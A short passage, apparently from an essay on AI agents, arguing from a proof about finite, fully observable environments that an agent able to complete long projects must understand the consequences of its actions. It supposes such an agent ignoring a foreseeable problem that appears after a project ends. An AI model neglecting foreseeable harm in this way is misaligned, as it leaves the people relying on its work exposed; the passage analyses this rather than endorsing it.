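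Skill at long tasks is more informative. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe, which excludes most real work. But if something similar holds more widely, an agent that reliably completes long and varied projects must know a good deal about the consequences of its actions. If that agent ignored a foreseeable problem that would appear the day after a project ended, its developers could not easily blame ignorance. They would still have to find out whether it did not care about the problem or believed it was someone else's responsibility.
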